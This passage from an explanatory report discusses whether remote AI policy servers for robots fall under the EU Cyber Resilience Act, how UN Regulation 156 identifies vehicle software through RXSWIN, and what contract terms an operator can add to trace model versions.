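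A policy server in the customer's own factory may not count as operating "at a distance". According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the phrase typically means outside the user's or organisation's environment, though the guidance doesn't rule out edge processing. For services that remain outside the product, manufacturers still owe due diligence on third-party dependencies, according to the consultancy Thomas Murray.

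Being in scope makes the manufacturer responsible for the server's security, but it doesn't by itself require that the robot be told which model version produced the output. The duties to report vulnerabilities and incidents have applied since 11 September 2026. The other duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

UN Regulation 156 has the most developed system for identifying software, but it covers only vehicles, not factory arms or walking robots. GSO (2024), which publishes the regulation as a Gulf standard, lists vehicle categories M, N, O, R, S and T, which include cars, lorries, trailers and tractors.

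The system uses an identifier called an RXSWIN, which the vehicle manufacturer defines for the software relevant to a particular type approval. If the vehicle doesn't store these identifiers, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the approval authority, and an inspector must be able to read them through a standard port. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* includes a proposal to remove the requirement to update this declaration after every version change.

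These versions belong to the vehicle or its control units. If a car received directions around an obstacle from a remote model, reading the port would identify the car's software but not necessarily the model. A manufacturer could include the remote model's digest in the declared version, but UNECE wrote these provisions for software on the vehicle.

An operator can ask for more than these laws require. The Cyber Resilience Act expressly allows any public or private organisation to set additional requirements when it buys products. A purchase contract for the example arm could require a signed version digest in every response, notice before each change, and access to version 7 for as long as an investigation might need it.
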